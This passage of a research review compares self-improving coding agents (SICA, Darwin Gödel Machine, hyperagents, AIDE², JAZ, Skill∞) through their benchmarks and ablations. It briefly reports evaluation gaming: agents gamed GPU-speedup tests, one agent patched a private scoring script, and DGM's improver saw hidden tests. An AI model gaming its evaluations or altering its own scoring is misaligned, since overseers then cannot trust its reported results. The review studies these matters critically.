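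        + 0.25 * (1 - min(1, time / 300 seconds))
```

If the agent runs out of time on a problem, its utility for that problem is halved. Suppose one version solves 50% of its problems at an average of $2 and 120 seconds each, with no timeouts. Its utility is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15, or 0.60. Another version solves 60% but averages $5 and 240 seconds per problem. Its utility is 0.30 + 0.125 + 0.05, or about 0.48. SICA would let the first version make the next edit even though it solves fewer problems.

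In the best-known result, Robeyns and colleagues' agent improved from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. For each task, the agent has to change a Python project so that hidden tests pass. The researchers used the same 50 tasks throughout the run, which lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. Most of the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one sub-agent that handled difficult reasoning used o3-mini.

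Progress was uneven. The score was 38% after round 4, 27% after round 8 and 47% after round 9. It fell back to 27% in round 13, then peaked at 53% in round 14 and finished at 51%. With only 50 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 percentage points, so many of the smaller changes may be noise, but the overall rise is too large to be. The recovery after round 13 also shows an advantage of SICA over STOP. SICA keeps a weak version in its archive as a record of what did not work, but uses an earlier, better version to make the next edit.

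However, the starting score of 17% partly reflects the test conditions. SICA had five minutes for each problem, and its first version could only edit a file by overwriting all of it. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit probably lowered the early scores and that much of the initial improvement came from faster editing and lower costs. These improvements are real, but they would matter less if the benchmark allowed more time.

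Gains on other tasks were smaller. LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, went from 65% to 71%. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, accuracy barely changed. The o3-mini model could already answer most of these questions by itself, and the main agent often just passed them to it. New code intended to guide the reasoning may even have interrupted it. A harness seems to help more when a task involves many steps and tools than when it mostly requires one long chain of reasoning.

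Robeyns and colleagues also found it hard to get the agent to suggest good new ideas. Early suggestions tended to shape later ones, so a run could spend several rounds on variations of one poor idea, such as caching open files. Always building on the best version makes this worse if all its descendants inherit the same approach.

### Branching from an archive

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, designed DGM to keep several lines of development open. It starts with one simple coding agent, which has a command line and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. One round of the SWE-bench experiment works as follows:

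1. DGM draws a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, studies the parent's code and the record of a task that it failed, then proposes one improvement.
3. The parent receives this proposal in the form of a GitHub issue and carries it out on its own codebase.
4. The new version attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising versions go on to a total of 200.
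5. Any version that runs and can still edit code joins the archive.

The draw in step 1 uses nearly the same weights as hyperagents do, but the midpoint stays at 50% instead of following the best scores. If two versions have equally many children, one that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%. The weaker version still has a chance, which mattered because the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two versions that scored lower than their parents.

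Step 2 is the handwritten step that no version of the agent can change. The prompt for o1 contains the parent's code, the log of its failed attempt, the patch it produced, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. In the prompt, the designers also ask for an improvement that would help with any software project, not just the failed task, and give practical advice, such as to keep tools general and avoid loops that might never end. In response, o1 lists several possible improvements, picks one and writes it up.

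Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why the agent could not make this diagnosis itself, and say they used o1 because it reasoned better than the other available models. Showing o1 the hidden tests also makes evaluation gaming possible, although the researchers inspected the logs and found no solutions written for particular tests.

The edits are ordinary software engineering. DGM changed the file tool so that the agent could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. Another edit made the agent start again if its finished patch was empty or changed only test files, up to a limit of three attempts. Later versions produced several solutions and used another model call to choose between them.

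### What DGM gained

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set.

The gain on Polyglot was 24 points on the sample but 16.5 on the full benchmark. A search that tries many versions and reports the one with the highest score tends to pick a version whose score on the sample was partly luck. Comparisons that use only the sample probably overstate the gains in the same way.

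Zhang and colleagues also ran several altered versions of DGM to find out which parts mattered:

| Setup | SWE-bench | Polyglot (sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best version is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: newest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

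When the original agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Self-editing appears to account for the remaining 11 and 10 points. Removing the archive eliminated almost all the improvement.

In the table, the system that always uses the best version as the parent imitates SICA's rule. It did hardly better than the fixed improver, even though its agents edited themselves. In these experiments, self-editing clearly helped only when the system could also branch from weaker versions. The table does not include a fixed improver that always edits the best version, so it is hard to say exactly how self-editing and branching interact.

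The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Three full DGM runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the method is fairly stable. But each altered version has only one reported score, and on a sample of 50 tasks a 10-point difference is just five tasks. The experiment also does not compare the designs at equal cost. On SWE-bench, a run with the fixed improver or without the archive cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. More money might not have closed the gap, because the fixed improver's progress slowed early on.

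The improvements carried over to other models for one agent but barely for the other. Zhang and colleagues took the best SWE-bench agent, which had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran it with two models it had not used before. They did the same with the best Polyglot agent, which had been tested with o3-mini.

| Agent developed on | Model swapped in | Starting agent | Best DGM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
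| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

They conclude that the gains generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot gains of just over one point add little support. Many of the Polyglot edits may have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models did not have.

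Transfer between the benchmarks was uneven as well. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. SWE-bench tasks often involve changes to several files, while a Polyglot task mostly asks for one new file, so practice on SWE-bench may teach more that is useful on other tasks.

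These scores come from models that date from 2023 to early 2025 and are now several generations old. When Zhang and colleagues checked in April 2025, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced was OpenHands, which people had designed. It scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks, also with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DGM had therefore started from a deliberately simple agent and roughly matched a good human-designed one on the same model. Such scores become outdated quickly, since switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised DGM's score to 59.5% without further edits to the agent.

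### When does skill at the task carry over to self-editing?

All four systems, like hyperagents, judge a new version mainly by how well it does the tasks, not by how well it edits agents. This works if the two skills improve together, which Zhang and colleagues call a key assumption of DGM. STOP similarly assumes that an improver that is good at improving task programs is more likely to be good at improving itself. Robeyns and colleagues hoped that better coding would help with later edits, so that gains would compound.

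It is reasonable to assume that a coding agent that gets better at SWE-bench tasks also gets better at editing itself. Both jobs require the agent to find its way around a codebase, change the right files and test the result. DGM makes the two jobs look almost identical by presenting each proposed improvement as a GitHub issue.

A coding benchmark also protects the agent's ability to edit its own code. If a change breaks the file editor, the agent will start failing tasks, and the system will detect the problem before it uses that version to make another edit.

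DGM provides some direct evidence that agents get better at editing their own code as they get better at coding. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. This suggests that the later agents were more reliable editors. The figure was also 32.5% in the run without an archive, where agents edited themselves but barely improved at coding, which is consistent with better coding being responsible for the better editing. However, being able to edit code at all is a low standard, so these results do not show that the later agents had better ideas about what to change.

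Choosing what to change is the part of self-editing that coding benchmarks test least. A GitHub issue already describes the problem, but a self-improving agent has to work out what its problem is. In DGM, o1 does this using a handwritten prompt. In SICA, the agent does it itself, and Robeyns and colleagues report that good ideas were hard to obtain. A self-edit could also take SICA around an hour, compared with about two minutes for an average benchmark problem. An agent might become much better at short, well-described tasks without becoming much better at long, open-ended ones.

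Even in coding, the highest-scoring version is not necessarily the best one to build on. Zelikman and colleagues make the same point about STOP in explaining why its scores need not rise every round. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this by scoring a version partly on how well its descendants perform.

The assumption is much weaker for poetry, where an instruction to avoid obvious rhymes might raise the score but wouldn't help the agent find a bug in a Python file. In paper review, a helpful edit might make the agent stricter about small samples. Some of that improvement could carry over, since an agent that gets better at spotting flaws in an argument may also get better at reading its own logs, but there is no particular reason to expect much.

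Unlike coding benchmarks, tasks like these also don't test whan agent can still edit code reliably. Suppose version A judges 60% of papers correctly but has a damaged file editor, so most of its edits fail. Version B judges 55% correctly and edits reliably. A system that selects by review accuracy will select A, and the damage will become apparent only when A has to produce the next version. Gödel Agent ran into a form of this problem on MGSM. Its mathematics score measured the code that answered the questions, so an edit could break the code for making further edits without lowering the score.

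A designer could add a few coding tasks to the score, which would catch broken editors but would still be a poor test of whether an agent chooses good improvements. The hyperagents of Zhang and colleagues instead have an improver that is itself editable, so it can develop even when the task does not build programming skill.

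## What did hyperagents gain by making the improver editable?

Outside coding, a good task score is weak evidence that an agent can improve agents. Hyperagents are designed for this case. Zhang and colleagues published the work in March 2026 and revised it that November, and the figures below come from the revision. They use the term "metacognitive self-modification" for edits that can change the improver itself.

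The editable improver did far better than the bare one it started as, but not clearly better than a system with task-specific instructions written by a person.

### Two roles in one repository

A hyperagent is a single program in the sense that one code repository holds both the task solver and the improver. According to *What is HyperAgents?*, Mintlify's third-party guide to the released code, `task_agent.py` solves the tasks and `meta_agent.py` does the editing. The improver can edit either file, along with the tools and helper code around them.

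At the start, both files do very little. The improver's first prompt is a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase, with no task, score or goal. The system also gives the improver the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left, but this prompt uses neither. The model might come across the results while exploring with its tools, but the prompt doesn't direct it to them until an edit to the improver adds that instruction.

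Zhang and colleagues kept the starting program this simple to leave many kinds of improvement open. The simplicity also affects their comparisons, because in an experiment that freezes the original improver, the improver remains this one-line prompt throughout.

The system then runs the self-editing loop from the first section. Unlike DGM's, its rule for picking parents uses a moving midpoint, which matters more as scores rise.

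Suppose two versions have equally many children, and one scores 0.3 and the other 0.1. With DGM's fixed midpoint of 0.5, the better version is 6.6 times as likely to become a parent. Later in the run, with scores of 0.7 and 0.5, the same 0.2 lead makes it only 1.8 times as likely. For hyperagents, the midpoint is the average of the three best scores. If that average equals the better version's score, the ratio is about 4.2 in both cases, so the lead has the same effect early and late in the run.

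### The tasks and the comparisons

The experiments cover coding, paper review, reward design for a robot, and grading mathematics solutions. For coding, Zhang and colleagues reused the Polyglot exercises and the models from the DGM experiments. Paper review is the accept-or-reject task from the first section, with 100 papers for training, 100 for choosing between versions, and 100 for the final test.

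In reward design, the agent writes a Python function that scores the movements of a simulated four-legged robot. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot to raise that score, and the agent is graded on how well the trained robot performs the task. During a run, the task is to walk forward at a set speed. In the final test, the agents write a reward function for a task they have not practised, which is to get the robot's torso as high as possible.

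A single run covers both paper review and reward design over 100 rounds and selects parents by their average score on the two tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet makes the edits and writes the reward functions, while GPT-4o judges the papers.

Each version first attempts a few tasks of each kind. If it scores zero on at least one kind, it skips the remaining tasks of both, and these count as zero. A version that designs good rewards but misformats its review decisions therefore gets only about half the robotics score it would otherwise earn, because three of its six robotics attempts are skipped, so a formatting problem in one kind of task can hold back the search in the other.

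Zhang and colleagues compare hyperagents with four other setups:

- **Fixed improver.** The original improver makes every edit, as in the first loop in the first section.
- **No archive.** The newest version is always the next parent.
- **Original DGM.** A handwritten step, designed for coding agents, decides what to improve.
- **Customised DGM.** The researchers rewrote that step for the new tasks.

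The paper reports the median of five runs for each method, with a 95% bootstrap confidence interval. To compute the interval, a program draws five results at random from the five runs, allowing repeats, and takes their median. It does this 1,000 times and discards the highest and lowest 2.5% of the medians. With only five runs, the median is the best run's result about 6% of the time, and the worst run's result equally often. Both shares exceed 2.5%, so the interval is in effect the range from the worst run to the best.

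### Coding: about the same gain as DGM

On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents' median share of tasks solved rose from 0.084 to 0.267, while DGM had improved from 0.142 to 0.307. Hyperagents gained slightly more (0.183 against 0.165), but even their best run, at 0.280, finished below DGM. On the 50-task training sample, both systems started at 0.140, and hyperagents reached a median of 0.340, compared with 0.380 for DGM.

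Zhang and colleagues call the improvements comparable, which is fair for the size of the gain but slightly overstates the final level. A large advantage would have been surprising here, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, which leaves less for an editable improver to add. It is more interesting that hyperagents gained as much as DGM without DGM's handwritten step, starting from a prompt that did not mention coding.

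### Paper review and robot rewards

The differences were much larger on the other two tasks. The table gives the median test score, with the range in brackets.

| Setup | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
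| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Customised DGM | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

On both tasks, every hyperagent run beat every run of the fixed improver, the version without an archive, and the original DGM. Each method had only five runs, but if two methods were equally good, a separation this complete would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The editable improver and the archive both clearly helped in this setting.

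The size of the gain in paper review is harder to judge, because the starting agent scored 0.0 for giving answers that the scoring code could not read. One version of the agent accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time, which implies that the conferences had accepted about half of them. An agent that guessed at random in the right format would therefore score about 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the median hyperagent run gained 0.21 and the customised DGM gained 0.09.

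Hyperagents still did well by this measure. The reviewer built for AI-Scientist-v2, a system that generates research papers, scored 0.630 on the same test. However, with 100 test papers, the standard error of a score near 0.7 is about 0.045, so the lead over that reviewer is less than two standard errors. The score also measures agreement with past decisions rather than the quality of the reviews. Zhang and colleagues did not control for the possibility that the models had memorised some of the published decisions.

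In reward design, the obvious reward function for the test rewards height. It produces a robot that stands as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The table shows exactly this score for the best runs of the fixed improver and of the version without an archive, and for the median run of the customised DGM, so the agents in those runs probably also settled on reward functions that make the robot stand.

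Hyperagents almost always produced reward functions that made the robot jump. Jumping is harder to discover, because the robot has to lower its torso before it can leave the ground. The lead over the customised DGM was small, at 0.024, but it reflects a different and better kind of solution. The evidence comes from only one robot and one test task.

### How weak was the fixed improver?

The fixed improver's 0.0 in paper review is the most surprising number in the table. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is a capable programmer and had 100 rounds to make the agent reply with a readable "accept" or "reject", but in most runs it never succeeded. Even the best run scored 0.130, well below random guessing.

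The one-line prompt is a likely explanation. The model had to modify a codebase without being told what the code was for or that records of its failures existed. In the hyperagent runs, early edits to the improver supplied this information. One edit added a routine that reads recent evaluation files, calculates a success rate and puts it in the prompt. Another told the model that its goal was to find weaknesses in the agent system. With a fixed improver, such edits may be archived but never run.

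Zhang and colleagues say that this control replicates the approach of ADAS, an earlier system with a fixed improver. Like ADAS, the control keeps its improver fixed, but that improver is their own minimal one. The result therefore shows that an editable improver beats a very poor fixed one, but it is little evidence about how an editable improver compares with a well-designed fixed one.

The customised DGM is the closest thing in the experiments to a well-designed alternative to hyperagents. Its handwritten step gives a model the agent's code, a description of the task, the evaluation report and the log, and asks for one general improvement. This step, which decides what to change, stays fixed, but the coding agent still edits itself, so the improver is only partly fixed. Hyperagents had the higher median on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant.

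Rewriting that one step raised DGM's paper-review score from 0.0 to 0.590. The published prompt is fairly generic, with slots for the task description and the results, so the customisation does not look like much work. For a team with one or two stable tasks, writing a good prompt for the improver may bring most of the benefit.

The case for hyperagents is stronger when there are many tasks or the tasks keep changing. In VentureBeat's *Meta researchers introduce hyperagents to unlock self-improving AI for non-coding tasks*, Jenny Zhang, the paper's first author, argues that handmade improvers can progress only as fast as people can maintain them, since someone has to step in whenever something breaks. The experiments support a version of this claim, because hyperagents did at least as well as a system with human-written guidance without anyone having to write that guidance.

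### What the improvers wrote for themselves

Zhang and colleagues examined the code changes and found that the hyperagents had built several tools that no prompt had asked for:

- A performance tracker stores the score of each version. It averages the last five scores and subtracts the average of the five before them, so a result of 0.05 means that recent versions are better by that much.
- A memory file holds dated notes that later versions consult before making an edit. The notes contain scores, guesses about why a change failed, and plans. One note observes that version 55 judged papers accurately but too harshly, that version 64 was more balanced, and that the next step should combine the two.
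- A check on the distribution of answers warns the improver when an agent gives nearly the same verdict on every paper. After it flagged the version that accepted 99% of papers, later edits raised accuracy from 49% to 63%.
- A planning rule changes the improver's prompt as the budget runs out. It suggests fundamental changes when more than five rounds remain, refinements when three to five remain, and only safe fixes after that.

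These tools cover much of what Liu and van der Schaar want agents to take over from their designers, namely planning what to learn and judging whether the plan worked. But some are cruder than their descriptions suggest. In a run of 100 rounds, a planning rule with these thresholds gives the same advice for about the first 95, though Zhang and colleagues present the rule as a sign that the system understands how the value of a change depends on its timing.

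Loggers and notes files are also unsurprising things for an LLM to write, because software projects often contain them. The notable part is that the model added them to the improver, where they could affect later edits.

The task agents changed as well. An early paper reviewer was told to be "rigorous and critical", which did not work reliably. A later version included the note that models respond better to "structured processes, not attitude instructions", and added a checklist of weaknesses and rules for turning them into a decision. In the published extracts, these steps are text within one prompt rather than separate stages of a program, and the best reviewer still has the instruction to reject when in doubt. For reward design, the biggest improvement came from listing the variables that exist in the simulator, which stopped the agent from writing functions that would not run.

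Zhang and colleagues credit the memory and the tracker with helping hyperagents improve in new domains. They base this on reading the code and did not remove either tool to see whether performance fell. The benefit could come mostly from something simpler, such as a prompt that contains the goal and the latest results.

### Measuring an improver by what it produces

A high task score does not show that the improver has become any better. To measure this directly, Zhang and colleagues introduce improvement@k, or imp@k. They take an improver, freeze it, and give it a starting task agent and k rounds in which to produce new ones:

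```
imp@k = test score of the best new agent - test score of the starting agent
```

A validation set determines which new agent is best, so picking a lucky result does not inflate the test score. If the improver were not frozen, it could get better during the measurement, and the result would mix its initial skill with what it learned along the way.

The measure treats gains of the same size as equal, although going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than going from 0.0 to 0.1. It works best for comparing improvers that start from equally good task agents, as they do here.

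The new domain was mathematics grading. An agent receives an Olympiad-level problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and marking guidelines, then awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and reward design. They did not simply take the highest scorer. Instead, they looked for the version whose descendants had improved the most, giving less weight to distant descendants:

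```
growth(i) = average over all descendants j of
            (score(j) - score(i)) * 0.6 ^ distance(i, j)
```

Suppose a version scores 0.50, its two children score 0.60 and 0.45, and a grandchild scores 0.70. The descendants' contributions are 0.060, −0.030 and 0.072, which average 0.034. A version that scores 0.75 but has only weaker descendants gets a negative value, so it ranks below the first. To reduce noise, only versions with at least three descendants were eligible.

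### The improver transferred without its task agent

A complete hyperagent contains both an improver and a task agent, so a gain in the new domain could come from either. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues took the edits that had produced each hyperagent and sorted them by the file they changed. Undoing the edits to either the improver or the task agent restored its original version without changing the other. They then ran every combination for 50 rounds with the improver frozen.

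| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

In the paper's strongest result, all five runs with a transferred improver reached at least 0.54, with or without the transferred task agent. Only one of ten runs with the original improver did.

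Comparing "improver only" with "neither" comes close to the swap test described in the first section. The transferred improver was clearly better. It had developed on paper review and reward design, so what it learned there was useful beyond those tasks.

The size of the gain again needs caution, because the starting agent scored 0.0 on grading due to its answer format. One grader that hyperagents later produced assumed that about 35% of solutions deserve full marks. If that is roughly right, an agent that gave every solution full marks in a readable format would score about 0.35, so more than half of the 0.630 may need no skill at grading. The rest is still substantial, given that ProofAutoGrader, a prompt that people designed for this benchmark, scored 0.670 on the same test.

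The researchers also transferred agents from the customised DGM runs, and these had a median imp@50 of 0.0. They conclude that DGM's gains outside coding came from the customised instructions and did not make its agents better at producing improved agents in general. This is plausible, but it follows partly from DGM's design, because a handwritten step decides what to change, so a run cannot learn to make that decision better and transfer the skill to other tasks.

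### The gains did not clearly compound

If better improvers lead to still better improvers, a hyperagent that has improved in one domain should get further in the next. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running hyperagents on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, this time with the improver editable throughout. Runs starting from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, and those starting from the original agent reached 0.610. The ranges overlapped heavily (0.550–0.720 and 0.510–0.680), and the difference was not statistically significant.

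A transferred improver therefore saved time. It reached about 0.63 within 50 rounds, while runs from scratch were at roughly the same level after 200. There is no good evidence that the transfer raised the level a run eventually reaches.

Comparing the two experiments suggests that further self-modification added almost nothing once a good improver existed. Transferred hyperagents reached 0.630 in 50 rounds with a frozen improver and 0.640 in 200 rounds with an editable one. The improver may already have been good enough for the task, or o4-mini, the model that did the grading, may have been near the limit of its ability.

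Zhang and colleagues respond that gains are harder to achieve at higher scores, so even modest ones are meaningful. That is a good reason not to expect a large difference, but an insignificant difference is still not evidence of compounding. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that improvements to the improver "accumulate across runs". When discussing this experiment, Zhang and colleagues write more cautiously that improvements can potentially accumulate, but their conclusion again describes the gains as compounding across runs. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* also reported that the gap was not significant.

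One more run combined a transferred improver with ProofAutoGrader as the starting task agent. After 200 rounds, the score on the test set had risen from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. Most of the improvement came from solutions that deserved partial credit, which ProofAutoGrader tended to mark as entirely right or entirely wrong. The new grader recognised 43 of the almost correct solutions, up from 13, but was somewhat worse at recognising fully correct ones.

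This shows that the method can improve both a solid human design and a deliberately empty one. The agent that beat ProofAutoGrader had started as ProofAutoGrader, although VentureBeat gives the impression that a hyperagent trained on papers and robots beat it by itself. The median scores of hyperagents that began without ProofAutoGrader stayed below 0.670.

### Computation, plateaus and the paper's own claims

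All these comparisons count rounds, but the amount of computation in a round can vary widely. An evolved improver may call the model many more times than the original did, up to a time limit, so part of its advantage could come from using more computation per round. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 100 rounds on paper review and reward design use about 84 million tokens, 33 million for editing and the rest for evaluation, but they did not compare the methods at equal computation.

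This probably matters little for the comparison with the fixed improver, since a prompt that failed for 100 rounds seems unlikely to succeed with a few more. It matters more for the comparison with the customised DGM, where the differences were already small.

Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible. A frozen model could produce the same plateau, because better prompts and tools can improve its performance only so far. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better in every setup. They might also make the one-line improver adequate, which would shrink the advantage of editing it.

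Zhang and colleagues conclude that their evidence shows useful improvements to both task agents and improvers, and that these improvements transfer between domains. The evidence comes from a limited set of benchmarks with fixed tasks, frozen models and fixed evaluation, and the main experiments also used a fixed rule for selecting parents. They say it does not "yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which they describe as a long-term motivation.

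The claim that hyperagents can "in principle" improve at any computable task adds little, since a fixed improver that writes Python can too.

### Evidence for editing more than for merging

Hyperagents make the improver editable and put it in the same program as the task agent. The transfer experiment helps show which of these two properties produced the gains. The researchers removed the improver from its hyperagent, froze it, and paired it with a task agent it had not developed alongside. Working as a separate, fixed improver, it performed about as well as the complete hyperagent (0.620 against 0.630).

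If the two roles had come to depend on each other, for example because the improver used routines in the task agent, restoring the original task agent should have hurt performance. It did not, which suggests that the shared program served mainly as a place where the improver could be edited.

The experiments show that a team could let an improver develop on one set of tasks, freeze it so that it can no longer change itself, and then use it on another set. The improver did develop inside a merged program, though, and it may have needed to. Working on its own code alongside the task agent's might have taught it something that a separate improver would have missed, which would be a reason to merge the two. The experiments neither support this possibility nor rule it out, because no setup developed an editable improver outside the task agent's program.

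## Why keep the improver and the improved agent apart?

Several systems from 2026 develop an improver outside the task agent's program, which the hyperagent experiments did not do. Others keep the two apart for engineering reasons: improving an agent and solving a task are different jobs, and it can help to give them different models, budgets and tests.

### A fixed improver keeps runs comparable

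In the simplest separated design, the improver never changes. ADAS, which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced in 2024, works this way. Its meta agent reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, writes a new agent as code, and adds it to the archive after a test. In the comparison with Gödel Agent, this search nearly doubled the starting score on MGSM.

A fixed improver can't damage its own editing code, and it makes experiments easier to interpret. Suppose researchers run a system with and without an archive. A fixed improver stays the same in both runs. But if each run can rewrite its improver, the two improvers may end up very different, which makes it hard to separate the archive's direct effect from its effect through the improver.

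*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that uses a fixed improver for a harder job, improving agents that do AI research. Such an agent receives some code and a way of scoring it, then tries to raise the score within a fixed dollar budget. The tasks include training machine-learning models, designing heuristics for combinatorial problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

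The improver is a research agent that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years. The agent it improves starts as a much simpler program. One step works as follows:

1. The improver reads the earlier agents and their grades, then rewrites the best agent so far.
2. The new agent works on every task and sees a public score for each solution it tries.
3. The system grades the agent's final solutions on private data that the agent can't see.
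4. If the average private grade is the highest yet, the improver edits this agent in the next step.

In an eight-day run, the improver proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which set a new best grade. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the improver's own score of 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more runs of the same protocol produced only two and four accepted rewrites. Since the improver was the same each time, that spread gives some idea of how much depends on luck.

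The final agent differed from the first mainly in how it searched and what it put in its prompts. The first agent always refined its highest-scoring solution. The final one divided its effort among five strategies, from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it continued the best solution under a different strategy. It also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left money for more attempts. On four benchmarks not used in the run, the final agent matched or beat the human-built one.

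Srikanth and colleagues also looked for evaluation gaming on 38 tests that the run had not used. An agent sped up a piece of GPU code in isolation, and the researchers then checked whether the speed-up held up in a real training program. The share of tests with gaming fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last. The share for the human-built agent was 39%, a difference of about three tests from the last agent.

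The final agent also contains a patch to one of the private scoring scripts, which had crashed on all its test cases whenever one of them failed. The patch was a sensible repair, but it means a rewrite could change the private grade without improving the agent's research.

In the main AIDE² run, the human-built agent makes every edit, although the paper describes AIDE² as rewriting its own code. Each accepted version becomes the next agent to be edited but never makes the edits, so this run is a long and well-tested example of improvement with a fixed improver.

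### A different model for each role

AIDE² ran the improver on Claude Opus 4.7 and the research agents on Gemini 3 Flash to keep costs down. Testing a new agent took far more model calls than proposing it, so using a stronger model for the proposals added little to the total cost. At the budgets used for the tests, Gemini 3 Flash also did as well as more expensive models.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, made a similar choice with JAZ, a framework in which an agent is little more than a loop that lets a model write and run code. JAZ adds one function, `invoke`, which calls a model with whatever inputs the program supplies. The model's code can call `invoke` again, so one agent can start others.

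In one self-improving system, a top-level agent acts as the improver, following instructions written in plain language. It worked through the 417 tasks in one part of AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday phone and computer apps. The improver sends batches of tasks to solver agents, reads the test results and the records of failed attempts, and rewrites the solvers' prompts and tools before the next batch. The improver ran on GPT-5.4 and the solvers on the cheaper GPT-5.4 nano.

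| Method | Tasks completed | Improver's cost | Solvers' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone, no learning between tasks | 67.5% | none | $10.20 |
| ACE, a handwritten improvement procedure | 69.9% | $17.10 | $13.50 |
| JAZ without its shared variables | 71.1% | $7.30 | $14.30 |
| JAZ | 74.2% | $9.90 | $10.90 |

The improver accounts for nearly half of JAZ's cost, even though the solvers do all the tasks. JAZ gains 6.7 points over the solver alone, almost three times the standard error of the difference. Its lead over the version without shared variables is only a little more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

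These figures show that a strong improver can raise the performance of a cheap solver. Every self-improving method in the comparison used the same two models, so the comparison doesn't test whether the pairing is better than using one model throughout.

Better evidence that the improver's model matters comes from *RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, not the Zhang and colleagues behind hyperagents). The study used the same small starting model, Qwen3-4B, for the task agent and tried three improvers on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming tasks. After five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the number of solved tasks by 40, Claude Sonnet 5 by 19 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 8. GPT-5.6 Sol also used more tokens, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work.

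A team can use two models with one program, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot runs showed. But when the improver and the solver share code, each edit to that code has to suit both models. With separate programs, a team can adapt the solver's prompts to a weak model without making the improver follow them too.

### Scoring an improver by its results

The hyperagent loop chooses parents by task score. Its researchers measured editing skill only afterwards, by taking the improver out and freezing it. A system that keeps the improver separate from the start can use that kind of measurement to develop the improver.

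*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load when it seems useful. A task skill helps with a particular kind of task, such as exporting the parts of a 3D scene. A meta-skill tells the agent how to improve other skills.

To score a meta-skill, the system gives it several task skills to improve and measures the results:

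```
gain(m, job)  = score(skill that m produces) - score(starting skill)
meta_score(m) = average gain over all the jobs
```

Suppose a meta-skill `m` raises one task skill from 40% to 60%, raises another from 30% to 35%, and lowers a third from 50% to 45%. Its meta-score is the average gain, (20 + 5 − 5) / 3, or about 6.7 points. The tasks come from different domains, which favours generally useful advice over tricks for one kind of task.

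An LLM agent follows the meta-skill to improve both task skills and the meta-skill itself. It studies records of failed attempts, writes one or two new versions, and has them tested. A reviewer agent that can't see the first agent's reasoning then rejects versions that change nothing important or that agents never load. The first agent, which can't edit the scoring, chooses among the rest using the scores and its own diagnosis.

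After this phase, the meta-skill stays as it is and serves as the improver for new task skills. On the 83 tasks of SkillsBench, which covers eight domains from software to finance, the results were:

| Source of the agent's skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| SkillEvolver, an optimiser with a fixed meta-skill | 54.5% |
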